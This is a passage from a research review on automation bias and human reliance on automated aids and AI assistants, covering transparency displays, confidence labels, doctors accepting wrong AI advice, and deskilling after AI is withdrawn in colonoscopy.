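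The full experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose half of users mishandle the first failure of a highly automated aid without a transparent display, and a quarter do so with the display, a less automated aid, or both. Researchers would then need about 100 people in each of four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the display helps more at the higher degree of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis, which found no sign that display design affected the trade-off, had far too little data to settle the question.

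### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Most transparency experiments measure how people respond to frequent errors rather than to a single unexpected one. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of these experiments using the same task. Participants, mostly students, choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each vehicle, allowing for conditions such as rain. An aid recommends one vehicle and is wrong in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, because it has overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect.

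With low transparency, the aid shows only how much weight it gives to each factor. With high transparency, it also shows its score for each vehicle and the conditions it has taken into account. An attentive user can then tell from a missing rain symbol that the aid has ignored the rain.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that people accepted 94 percent of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88 percent with medium transparency. They rejected incorrect recommendations about equally often at both levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found the same pattern among 131 students, who also decided faster and reported less workload with high transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments. On average,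 transparency led people to accept correct recommendations more often, but it did not lead them to reject incorrect ones more often.

The papers nevertheless describe this as more accurate use of automation. They measure sensitivity, a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and bias, a person's general tendency to agree. Let H be the share of right advice a person accepts, F the share of wrong advice the person accepts, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

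sensitivity = z(H) – z(F)

bias = –½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative bias means a tendency to agree with the aid. Suppose a person rejects 70 percent of wrong advice at both levels of transparency, but accepts 88 percent of right advice at the lower level and 94 percent at the higher. Sensitivity rises from 1.70 to 2.08, a real improvement, but all of it comes from cases in which the aid was right. The person catches the same share of the aid's errors at both levels.

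In one of the two new experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues ran, transparency seems to have changed only the tendency to agree with advice. Their 73 participants accepted 88 percent of right advice with low transparency and 92 percent with high. Bias shifted further toward agreeing, from –0.30 to –0.48, while sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, did not change significantly. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.7, that shift in bias would reduce the share of wrong advice rejected from about 71 to 64 percent. The measured rejection rate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

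Agreeing with the aid more often can still be sensible. The aid was right in 80 percent of cases, so a person with a sensitivity of 1.7 would be most accurate with a bias of about –0.82, a much stronger tendency to agree than participants showed. The shift from –0.30 to –0.48 would raise overall accuracy from about 84 to 86 percent. It would do more harm than good only if accepting wrong advice were more than about twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, which could easily be true in a cockpit or an operating theatre.

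These experiments measure rejection of wrong advice less precisely than acceptance of right advice. Each participant in the 2025 experiments received about 10 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones at each level of transparency, so the random error in one person's rejection rate was about three times as large as in their acceptance rate. Pooling six experiments reduces this error, but all six used nearly the same task.

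Results from other groups vary more. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and describes one in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when transparency increased. In an experiment Bhaskara and colleagues published in 2021, however, people rejected wrong advice less often with more transparency.

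### Letting people ask for an explanation

People may ignore an explanation that is always on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned that people who request one would read it more carefully, so they let participants choose between low and high transparency on each mission.

Participants who could choose the level of transparency made no more accurate decisions than when the experimenters fixed it. In the two experiments, they chose high transparency on 39 and 43 percent of missions, although it took no extra time to load, and a fifth of them never chose it. In the first experiment, participants also reported more workload when they had to choose.

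Participants asked for more information when a mission looked difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cut their bonus by more (40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones). Asking based on how difficult a case looks is a weak defence against automation errors, because an aid can be wrong about a case that looks easy, and then nothing prompts the user to ask.

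Transparency seems to help more with practice. In the second experiment, high transparency produced better sensitivity than low transparency among people in their last block of trials, but not among people in their first. A study that lasts an hour or two may therefore underestimate how much a transparent display can help experienced users.

### Licensed operators and larger systems

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, whose control-room study had found no lumberjack effect, also tested transparency with licensed nuclear crews. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) reports three experiments in a full-scope simulator. The first two dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective functions, and the third with automation of whole procedures.

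According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators in the first two experiments saw automatic activity displayed next to the component concerned and received verbal messages. They responded faster to plant upsets, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

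In the third experiment, the automation started up a plant from cold, and two extra displays showed the automation's current step, alerts, and past and planned actions. These displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. Operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked the system less often.

Wickens's argument implies that transparency should help most where automation does most, because operators have more to lose track of. The nuclear results suggest the opposite, but the three experiments differed in display layout as well as degree of automation. The first two showed the useful information where operators were already looking, while the third put it on separate screens that may have drawn attention away from the plant. Most of the upsets were also plant faults rather than wrong output from the automation, so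 even the good results are only indirect evidence about automation failures.

| Test of transparency | Routine work | When something went wrong | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side view for air traffic control | Slightly better | Much better at the first wrong recommendation | No result given |
| Uncrewed vehicles, six experiments pooled | More right advice accepted, faster decisions | No better at rejecting wrong advice | Lower |
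| Nuclear components, two experiments | More goals achieved | Faster responses, more deviations noticed | Lower |
| Nuclear procedures, one experiment | No clear change | Fewer deviations noticed | No change |

"Transparent" can describe very different displays. Many designers follow a model that the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels cover the automation's goals, the reasons for its advice, and the outcomes it projects. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, found that researchers put different information at the same level, even within one laboratory. Only some of the predicted effects on performance and trust appeared, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. They judged it premature to treat the model as validated.

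In some fields, "transparent" has the opposite meaning and describes a system that the user doesn't notice. Skraaning and colleagues point to emails between Boeing's developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing deliberately made MCAS, the program involved in the 737 MAX crashes, invisible in this sense.

### Showing how sure the aid is

A confidence rating might help users predict errors, so they could check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, about half the participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. These participants were told that the labels meant 90 and 60 percent accuracy, and the aid's actual accuracy matched.

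Participants clearly used the confidence labels. When a label showed lower confidence, they took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. Overall, they did no better than participants without labels. High transparency did not help them use the labels better, although the researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to consult the explanation.

The labels could not have helped much. A person with a sensitivity of 1.7 who always chose the most accurate level of agreement would be right about 84 percent of the time without labels. With labels, the same person would agree more at 90 percent and less at 60 percent, and would be right about 86 percent of the time. Real users do not adjust perfectly, so they would probably gain less, and an experiment could easily miss even a two-point gain.

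Confidence ratings help more when they separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts its result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on icing advice for pilots. The aid was right 89 percent of the time when it reported high confidence but only 25 percent when it reported low confidence. Pilots who saw these ratings followed less wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice. That is a good rule when there are two options, but it also meant rejecting the quarter of that advice that was right.

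Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence ratings. Their participants steered a ship to avoid a collision, and an aid recommended which way to turn. People followed the aid less often on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues attribute this to people trusting the aid less because it made more errors on those problems. Its advice may still have been better than the person's own judgment.

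Their other experiment tested the effect of explaining in advance that the aid now took account of the collision rules that ships follow, such as passing behind the other vessel. People followed the aid more often than in an earlier study, and their ships passed at safer distances. But the earlier aid had not taken the rules into account, so the new advice may have been easier to accept simply because it conflicted less often with rules that participants had already learned.

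According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed, and made people rely more on automation. The meta-analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures, but it combined displays of raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an aid works. Its average is therefore consistent with particular experiments in which confidence ratings did not help.

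The aids in these recent experiments followed fixed rules, and their explanations of each recommendation faithfully showed their mistakes. If a machine-learning system's explanation sounded reasonable but did not show where the answer had gone wrong, even a careful reader could not use it to find an error like the missing rain symbol.

### Leaving the choice to the person

If people accept explained recommendations too readily, a designer could provide the analysis without the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students and the uncrewed-vehicle task. Some students saw no extra information, some saw the system's score for each vehicle, and some also saw how the system calculated the scores. Each student did half the missions with a recommendation and half without one.

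This experiment comes closest, among those on uncrewed vehicles, to testing transparency at two degrees of automation, because analysis alone is an early stage and a recommendation adds a later one. People were better at judging whether the system's information was accurate when it made no recommendation, probably because they examined the information more closely. But they also chose the right vehicle less often, took longer to choose, and rated the system as less usable. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

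Closer scrutiny therefore did not produce better decisions overall. The average combines missions in which the system's information was right with those in which it was wrong, so worse decisions in the first group could hide better decisions in the second. The two conditions may also have been more similar than they seem, because in the 40 percent of missions where one factor dominated, the graph showed the system's preferred vehicle almost as plainly as a recommendation would have.

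### Asking for a judgment first

Another option is to hide the recommendation until the person has given an answer. This should keep people from seeing what the aid has led them to expect, as some of the Berlin students may have done.

Answering separately could help a person catch an aid's errors. Suppose the person and the aid each choose correctly between two options 77 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person follows the aid, 23 percent of the decisions are wrong. If both answer separately, they disagree in about 35 percent of cases, which gives the person a reason to look again. Both are wrong, with no disagreement to alert the person, in only about 5 percent of cases. If the person is wrong in half the cases that the aid gets wrong, the share where both are wrong rises to about 12 percent.

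The drawback is that the person has to do the whole task. An aid that cuts a five-minute decision to two minutes saves no time if the person first spends five minutes on their own answer, and resolving disagreements takes more time. This arrangement can even make overall performance worse, as it did in the 1980 experiment with a computer aid.

A more practical version would require a prior judgment only for some cases, chosen at random or according to their stakes. The designer should probably choose these cases, since stakes hardly affected what information participants requested in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment.

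Asking people only to look at a case first is a weaker intervention. In the same experiment, participants viewed each mission's conditions for six seconds and rated its difficulty before they saw the advice, but they did not have to choose a vehicle. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that this preview had weakened the usual benefit of transparency, and they removed the preview from their second experiment. They also changed other features, so the effect of the preview alone is unknown.

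### Showing people a failure in training

Training with failures is meant to weaken the expectation that the aid will be right. In the second Berlin experiment, seeing an early failure kept roughly one student in six from following a later wrong diagnosis. Because the experiment had so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 40 to one in three.

The early failure also lowered students' trust, and people who distrust an aid may reject its correct advice too. In the earlier uncrewed-vehicle experiment, people with medium transparency accepted less of the correct advice from a less reliable aid than from a more reliable one. With high transparency, they accepted about the same amount from both.

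Bahner and colleagues' 2008 experiments also support this kind of training, but it has to include wrong advice from the aid. Practising with a blank screen teaches operators to work without the aid but not to notice its errors. Refresher sessions are probably also necessary, since the lesson may fade over years of correct advice.

### Choosing a remedy

The designs with the best evidence of reducing losses when the aid failed gave people a reason to doubt it that was independent of its own reasoning. The side view showed controllers the other aircraft, and the early failure showed students that the diagnosis could be wrong. The side view was tested in one experiment with 48 people, and the early failure in a few experiments from one laboratory.

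Explanations of the aid's calculations mainly led people to accept more right advice. Confidence labels increased reliance in some cases and reduced it in others, with no net gain unless the labels clearly distinguished right advice from wrong. Greater reliance can still be useful. In the ship study that preceded Pharmer and colleagues' experiments, the aid was right 87 percent of the time but people followed it only 71 percent of the time, so relying on it more would probably have improved their average result. Designers worried about rare, severe failures have much less reason to want greater reliance.

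Transparency and failure training may work better together, because each could offset the other's weakness. Seeing failures makes people check more but may lead them to reject some correct advice, and a transparent display seems to help them keep accepting it. An experiment could test the combination by giving people transparency, failure training, both or neither, and then a single unexpected failure after a long run of correct advice.

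## Gains and losses with AI that advises or drafts

Most of the aids described so far followed fixed rules and did one narrow job. An AI assistant advises or drafts while a person decides what to use, and many assistants can attempt almost any task a person can describe. They usually run on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on people using generative AI for work and reports productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments.

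These averages combine work the AI did well with work it got wrong, and more than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warn that some of the gains may come from "passive pasting", where people submit the AI's output unchanged, so their work is only as good as that output. To measure how much an AI error harms performance, researchers have to compare people without AI, people with correct output and people with wrong output.

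In an early experiment in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4. Those using GPT-4 did better on tasks within the model's abilities, but they reached the right answer less often on a task the researchers had chosen to lie beyond those abilities. The experiment popularised the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. The boundary is still uneven, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

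### Adjusting to how often the AI is wrong

People can allow for an assistant's errors only if they notice how often it makes them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on each of a set of new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

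The bidding rules rewarded participants for bidding exactly what the chance was worth. Those who expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration should have bid 45 cents after seeing one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. The actual averages were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids fell as failures increased, but only by 6 cents, when the error rates justified a drop of 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability. That could explain why the bids were low, but it less easily explains why they changed so little with the number of failures.

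Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage use more than failures on hard ones, since an assistant that gets simple things wrong seems unpredictable. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment measured how much people wanted to use the tool, so it covers reliance but not routine performance or failure recovery.

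### Correct answers, wrong answers and no help

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured both the gains and the losses. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. The model was GPT-4o, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

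In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. With these effects, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than 62 percent of the time before people did worse on average. Participants mostly failed to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, a blog post that quotes a news report on the experiments, reports that participants accepted 73 percent of faulty answers and overruled 20 percent. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had erred. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when participants were paid and given feedback on each problem.

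Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and explain it with a theory that treats AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation. Automation bias also predicts these results, so they do not require the new theory. One also cannot tell from a final answer whether a person skipped checking or checked and was persuaded. Manzey and colleagues could tell the difference only because they recorded which readings their students opened.

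People can also protect themselves by not answering. In five experiments, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and they let participants decline to answer any question.

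The second experiment had 812 participants. Those who could not consult the AI declined to answer 17 percent of the questions and answered 28 percent correctly. Those who could consult it declined 1 percent and answered 10 percent correctly. Their average confidence was 76 on the researchers' scale, compared with 30 for those without AI.

Some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. They asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 questions out of six compared with 5.4, and gave more correct answers, though still only 17 percent. Declining every question would have cost nothing, but if these percentages count every question, people with AI lost about 6 cents a question and people without it lost about 1 cent.

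Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the drop in declined answers, because the advice was almost always wrong. But following the advice could have seemed sensible to participants who knew only that chatbots usually answer factual questions well. Their confidence is harder to defend, since they had no way to check the details. The experiments had no condition with correct advice, so they measure the loss from AI advice but not the gain.

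### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors have more knowledge with which to check an AI's answer, and researchers have tested several groups of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

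The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with flawed recommendations, it was about 28 points on each of those. The physicians did not have to look at the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent in each group did.

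The trial had no group without AI, so its gap combines the benefit physicians lost by not getting a correct recommendation with the harm from getting a wrong one. The same problem affects a much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

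*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) recorded each doctor's answer before and after AI advice, which makes it possible to separate harm from lost help. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could revise their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model with public weights. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

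The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. With its advice, the doctors' accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent on the questions CORA answered correctly and fell from 52 to 34 percent on those it got wrong. Without the unaided answers, the study would have shown a 56-point gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice, like the gaps in the mammogram experiment. Only about 18 of those points are harm from wrong advice. Another 16 are the improvement from correct advice, and 21 arise because the questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors.

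| Experiment | Participants and AI | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people in three experiments, GPT-4o | Baseline | 25 points above baseline | 15 points below baseline |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment, no payment for accuracy | 812 people including the paid groups, Step 3.5 Flash | 28% | No such condition | 10% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians, Llama 4 Scout | 73% where the AI was correct, 52% where it was wrong | 90% | 34% |
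| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, simulated AI | No such condition | 80–82% | 20–46% |
| Trial in Pakistan | 44 physicians, GPT-4o | No such condition | 85% | 73%, with errors in half the cases |

The doctors in the dermatology study could partly tell correct advice from wrong. When they disagreed with CORA, they switched to its answer in 64 percent of the cases where it was right and gave up their own correct answer in 35 percent of the cases where it was wrong. The cited sources seem to have influenced them. Doctors kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did.

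The difference is large, but Chanda and colleagues did not assign the doctors to see good or bad citations. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read its sources more generously, in which case the citations did not change the doctor's mind. Asking for a person's judgment first, a proposed remedy, also did not fully protect these doctors. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they still gave up a correct one in 17 of 48 cases.

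### Doctors who reject correct advice

CORA alone was right in 87.5 percent of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the doctors who used it, so the doctors would have done better on average by accepting all its answers. They were right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong. But they kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the correct one, and in another six they changed a correct answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with the correct one.

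Other studies have found similar shortfalls. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), an early randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found that giving doctors GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

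Deferring to such an AI could still be a mistake if its rare errors are the most harmful ones. None of these experiments weighted errors by how much they would harm a patient.

### Who gains and who loses

In several of these studies, the people who gained most from correct output also lost most from wrong output. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output removed much of the benefit. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists lost less from wrong suggestions than beginners. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking less, followed the chatbot more readily.

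The gains when an assistant is right and the losses when it is wrong both depend on how much a person relies on it, so anything that raises reliance should raise both. This pattern resembles the lumberjack effect, except that it comes from greater reliance by the user rather than greater automation of the system. An employer who gives an assistant to novices because their routine gains are largest is also giving it to the people least able to catch its mistakes.

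*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely and wrong support reduced accuracy below the unaided level. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. Ten times the odds would raise a 50 percent chance of an accurate decision to 91 percent.

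### Whether better AI makes each error worse

Most of these experiments used AI models that their developers have since surpassed. A better model makes fewer errors, but people may check its work less, so the total harm could rise or fall.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is the best-known evidence for the pessimistic view. He gave recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Those with the better AI put in less effort, which outweighed the benefit of the better recommendations, so they judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI. But the AI's quality was limited, and lost effort would do less harm with an assistant that was almost always right.

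The diagram experiment suggests the opposite. When the error rate fell from 50 to 10 percent, bids to use the tool rose by less than a third. If the loss from each error were proportional to the bid, total losses from errors would fall by about three quarters. This assumption is optimistic, because people who use a tool slightly more often may check its output much less carefully, which the bids do not measure.

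A trial with a more accurate AI gives some reassurance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes pathologists who diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI's prediction. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3 percent), and in 12 of those 120 (10 percent) a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the error. In the dermatology study, where the AI was wrong five times as often, doctors gave up a correct answer in 18 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. If reliability made people careless, the pathologists' figure should have been the higher one. However, the two studies differ in the doctors, the task and the way advice appeared, and with so few errors the difference between 10 and 18 percent could be due to chance.

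The dermatology study can also be used to estimate how much more harm each error could do. Doctors working alone were right on 52 percent of the questions that CORA got wrong. If they had followed every wrong answer, their accuracy on those questions would have fallen by 52 points instead of 18. The errors of an assistant that was wrong in fewer than about 4.4 percent of cases would therefore reduce average accuracy less than CORA's did, even if doctors followed it blindly. That threshold would fall to about 2.3 percent if the better assistant failed mainly on easy questions that every doctor would have answered correctly.

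The pattern of errors may matter as much as their number, especially when an AI fails on tasks a person would get right. People did not bid much less for the diagram tool after seeing it fail on easy tasks, which suggests they do not take special care against such failures.

A developer's test results can also overstate how reliable an assistant will be in use. When CORA ran on GPT-5 instead of Llama 4, it correctly answered 93 percent of the multiple-choice questions that Chanda and colleagues used to compare the models. It correctly answered 80.5 percent of open-ended questions drawn from case reports published after the models finished training. Open-ended questions are harder, so the unfamiliar cases explain at most part of the difference. A doctor who relied on the 93 percent figure could still trust CORA too much.

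### Reliability and the degree of automation

The experiments that separate the effects of correct and wrong AI output keep the degree of automation constant. Shaw and Nave's participants always had the same kind of chatbot, and the dermatologists always saw an answer with its sources. Anthis and colleagues varied how often the tool failed, but not how much of the work it did. These experiments show that wrong output does harm, but not whether the harm increases when the AI does more of the task.

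Marcoccia and colleagues came close to such a comparison by accident. Participants had to ask for the AI's answer in their third experiment, while it appeared automatically in their fourth. Without payment for accuracy, participants answered 11 percent of the questions correctly when they had to ask and 7 percent when the answer appeared automatically. With payment, the figures were 16 and 14 percent. This is weak evidence that unrequested advice misleads slightly more, because different people took part in the two experiments and most participants in the third asked for advice anyway.

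The format of advice can also change how much of the decision an assistant makes, since a list of possible diagnoses leaves more to the doctor than a single answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiology advice in a standard format raised accuracy by 5 points over working without AI, and a list of diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. Overall, physicians with advice did better than those without, so the format appears to matter for the routine gain. A test of the trade-off would have to compare the formats on cases where the model was wrong.

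An assistant that drafts a report or a program is at a later stage of automation than one that answers a question, because it carries out the work as well as selecting the content. An inattentive person has to write something down for wrong advice to enter the work, but errors in a draft stay there unless the person removes them. This resembles the difference between a system that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody objects. Drafts are also harder to study, because a long text can be mostly right with an error in one place, and an experimenter has to decide how much of it to count as wrong.

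Some people who use AI drafts worry about the time it takes to check them. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, analysed more than 120 articles, along with online discussions, by software interface designers. Most were optimistic about handing repetitive work to AI, but one complained that checking the output cancelled the time saved. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a user who finds that checking cancels the time saved has an incentive to stop checking.

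An experiment could settle much of this by giving groups of people different kinds of help from the same model. One group would receive only relevant evidence, another a few options, another a single answer and another a finished draft, while a further group would work alone. The researchers would plant the same errors in each kind of help. If the loss from those errors grew from evidence to draft, the lumberjack effect would hold for AI assistants. If only the frequency of errors mattered, designers could concentrate on accuracy.

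Remedies also show different results when researchers plant errors in the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained errors. Physicians who saw both the recommendations and a warning signal based on three other models' ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

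### After the AI is taken away

An assistant may also be unavailable, for example when a service goes down or a doctor moves to a hospital without it. The closest equivalent to the return-to-manual experiments comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI before and after they began using it regularly. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5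 percentage points.

The study was observational, so AI may not be the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings. For instance, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, they would find fewer in the remaining examinations even if they were as skilled as before.

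In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Norway in which thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers deliberately took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

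| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Inexperienced doctors found more growths with the AI, but experienced doctors did not. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but their patients had changed. In the last phase, more patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer growths. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding a growth were almost the same as before the AI.

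The Norwegian result is reassuring but imprecise. For all 13 doctors together, it is consistent with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two. A loss of two to four points would fit both this result and the observational study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did at most 25 examinations each in the last phase. The study had no comparison group working without AI over the same years, so ordinary practice could have improved the doctors' skills while reliance on the AI eroded them, leaving no visible change.

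Other colonoscopy researchers also disagree about deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the evidence a reassuring signal. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of cancer detection, describes the studies of deskilling as inconsistent.

### Lost skill or failed recovery

Even a clear fall in performance after the AI is withdrawn would not show that failure recovery had become worse. Shukla and colleagues describe deskilling, the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, separately from being out of the loop, which means losing track of what is happening.

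A doctor who starts a colonoscopy without AI knows that it is missing, so nobody has to notice a failure or take over halfway through. The examination therefore tests skill and habit, but not the ability to detect a fault or work out what the automation had been doing. A doctor whose skill is intact could pass this test and still miss a growth when the software is running but fails to mark it. A doctor who has lost some skill may do well enough when warned that the software is unavailable, but poorly when it stops without warning.

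After months of watching for marks on the screen, a doctor may search less actively out of habit, even though they can still recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which could mean either a changed habit or a lost skill. A doctor can probably change a habit within a few examinations, while recovering a lost skill may need retraining.

Researchers could separate these causes by following doctors for longer after the AI is withdrawn. If detection recovered within days, habit would be the more likely explanation. Lost skill would be more likely if detection recovered only after weeks of practice, or not at all. A comparison group that never used AI would show how much doctors improve or decline anyway. To measure failure recovery, researchers would have to make the AI miss growths without warning. This would be unethical with patients,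 but they could use recorded examinations in which they already know where the growths are.

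## Whether the trade-off extends to AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal and carries out a series of actions toward it, such as searching and editing files and running programs, whereas an AI assistant only advises or drafts. Most of the evidence about agents comes from software development, where people use them most. If the lumberjack effect applies to agents, developers should get more done with an agent than with a simpler aid but have more trouble when it makes a mistake.

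### One repair done three ways

A developer could use three kinds of AI tool to fix an online shop that charges the wrong price when a customer enters two discount codes. With a tool that suggests code, the developer finds the faulty code and starts typing, and the tool offers to finish each line. With a chat assistant, the developer describes the fault, pastes in the code, and gets back a drafted change to read, copy and test. With an agent, the developer types one instruction, and the agent finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before they merge it into the shared code.

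| Step | Suggested lines | Drafted change | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Person | Both | AI |
| Choosing the repair | Both | AI | AI |
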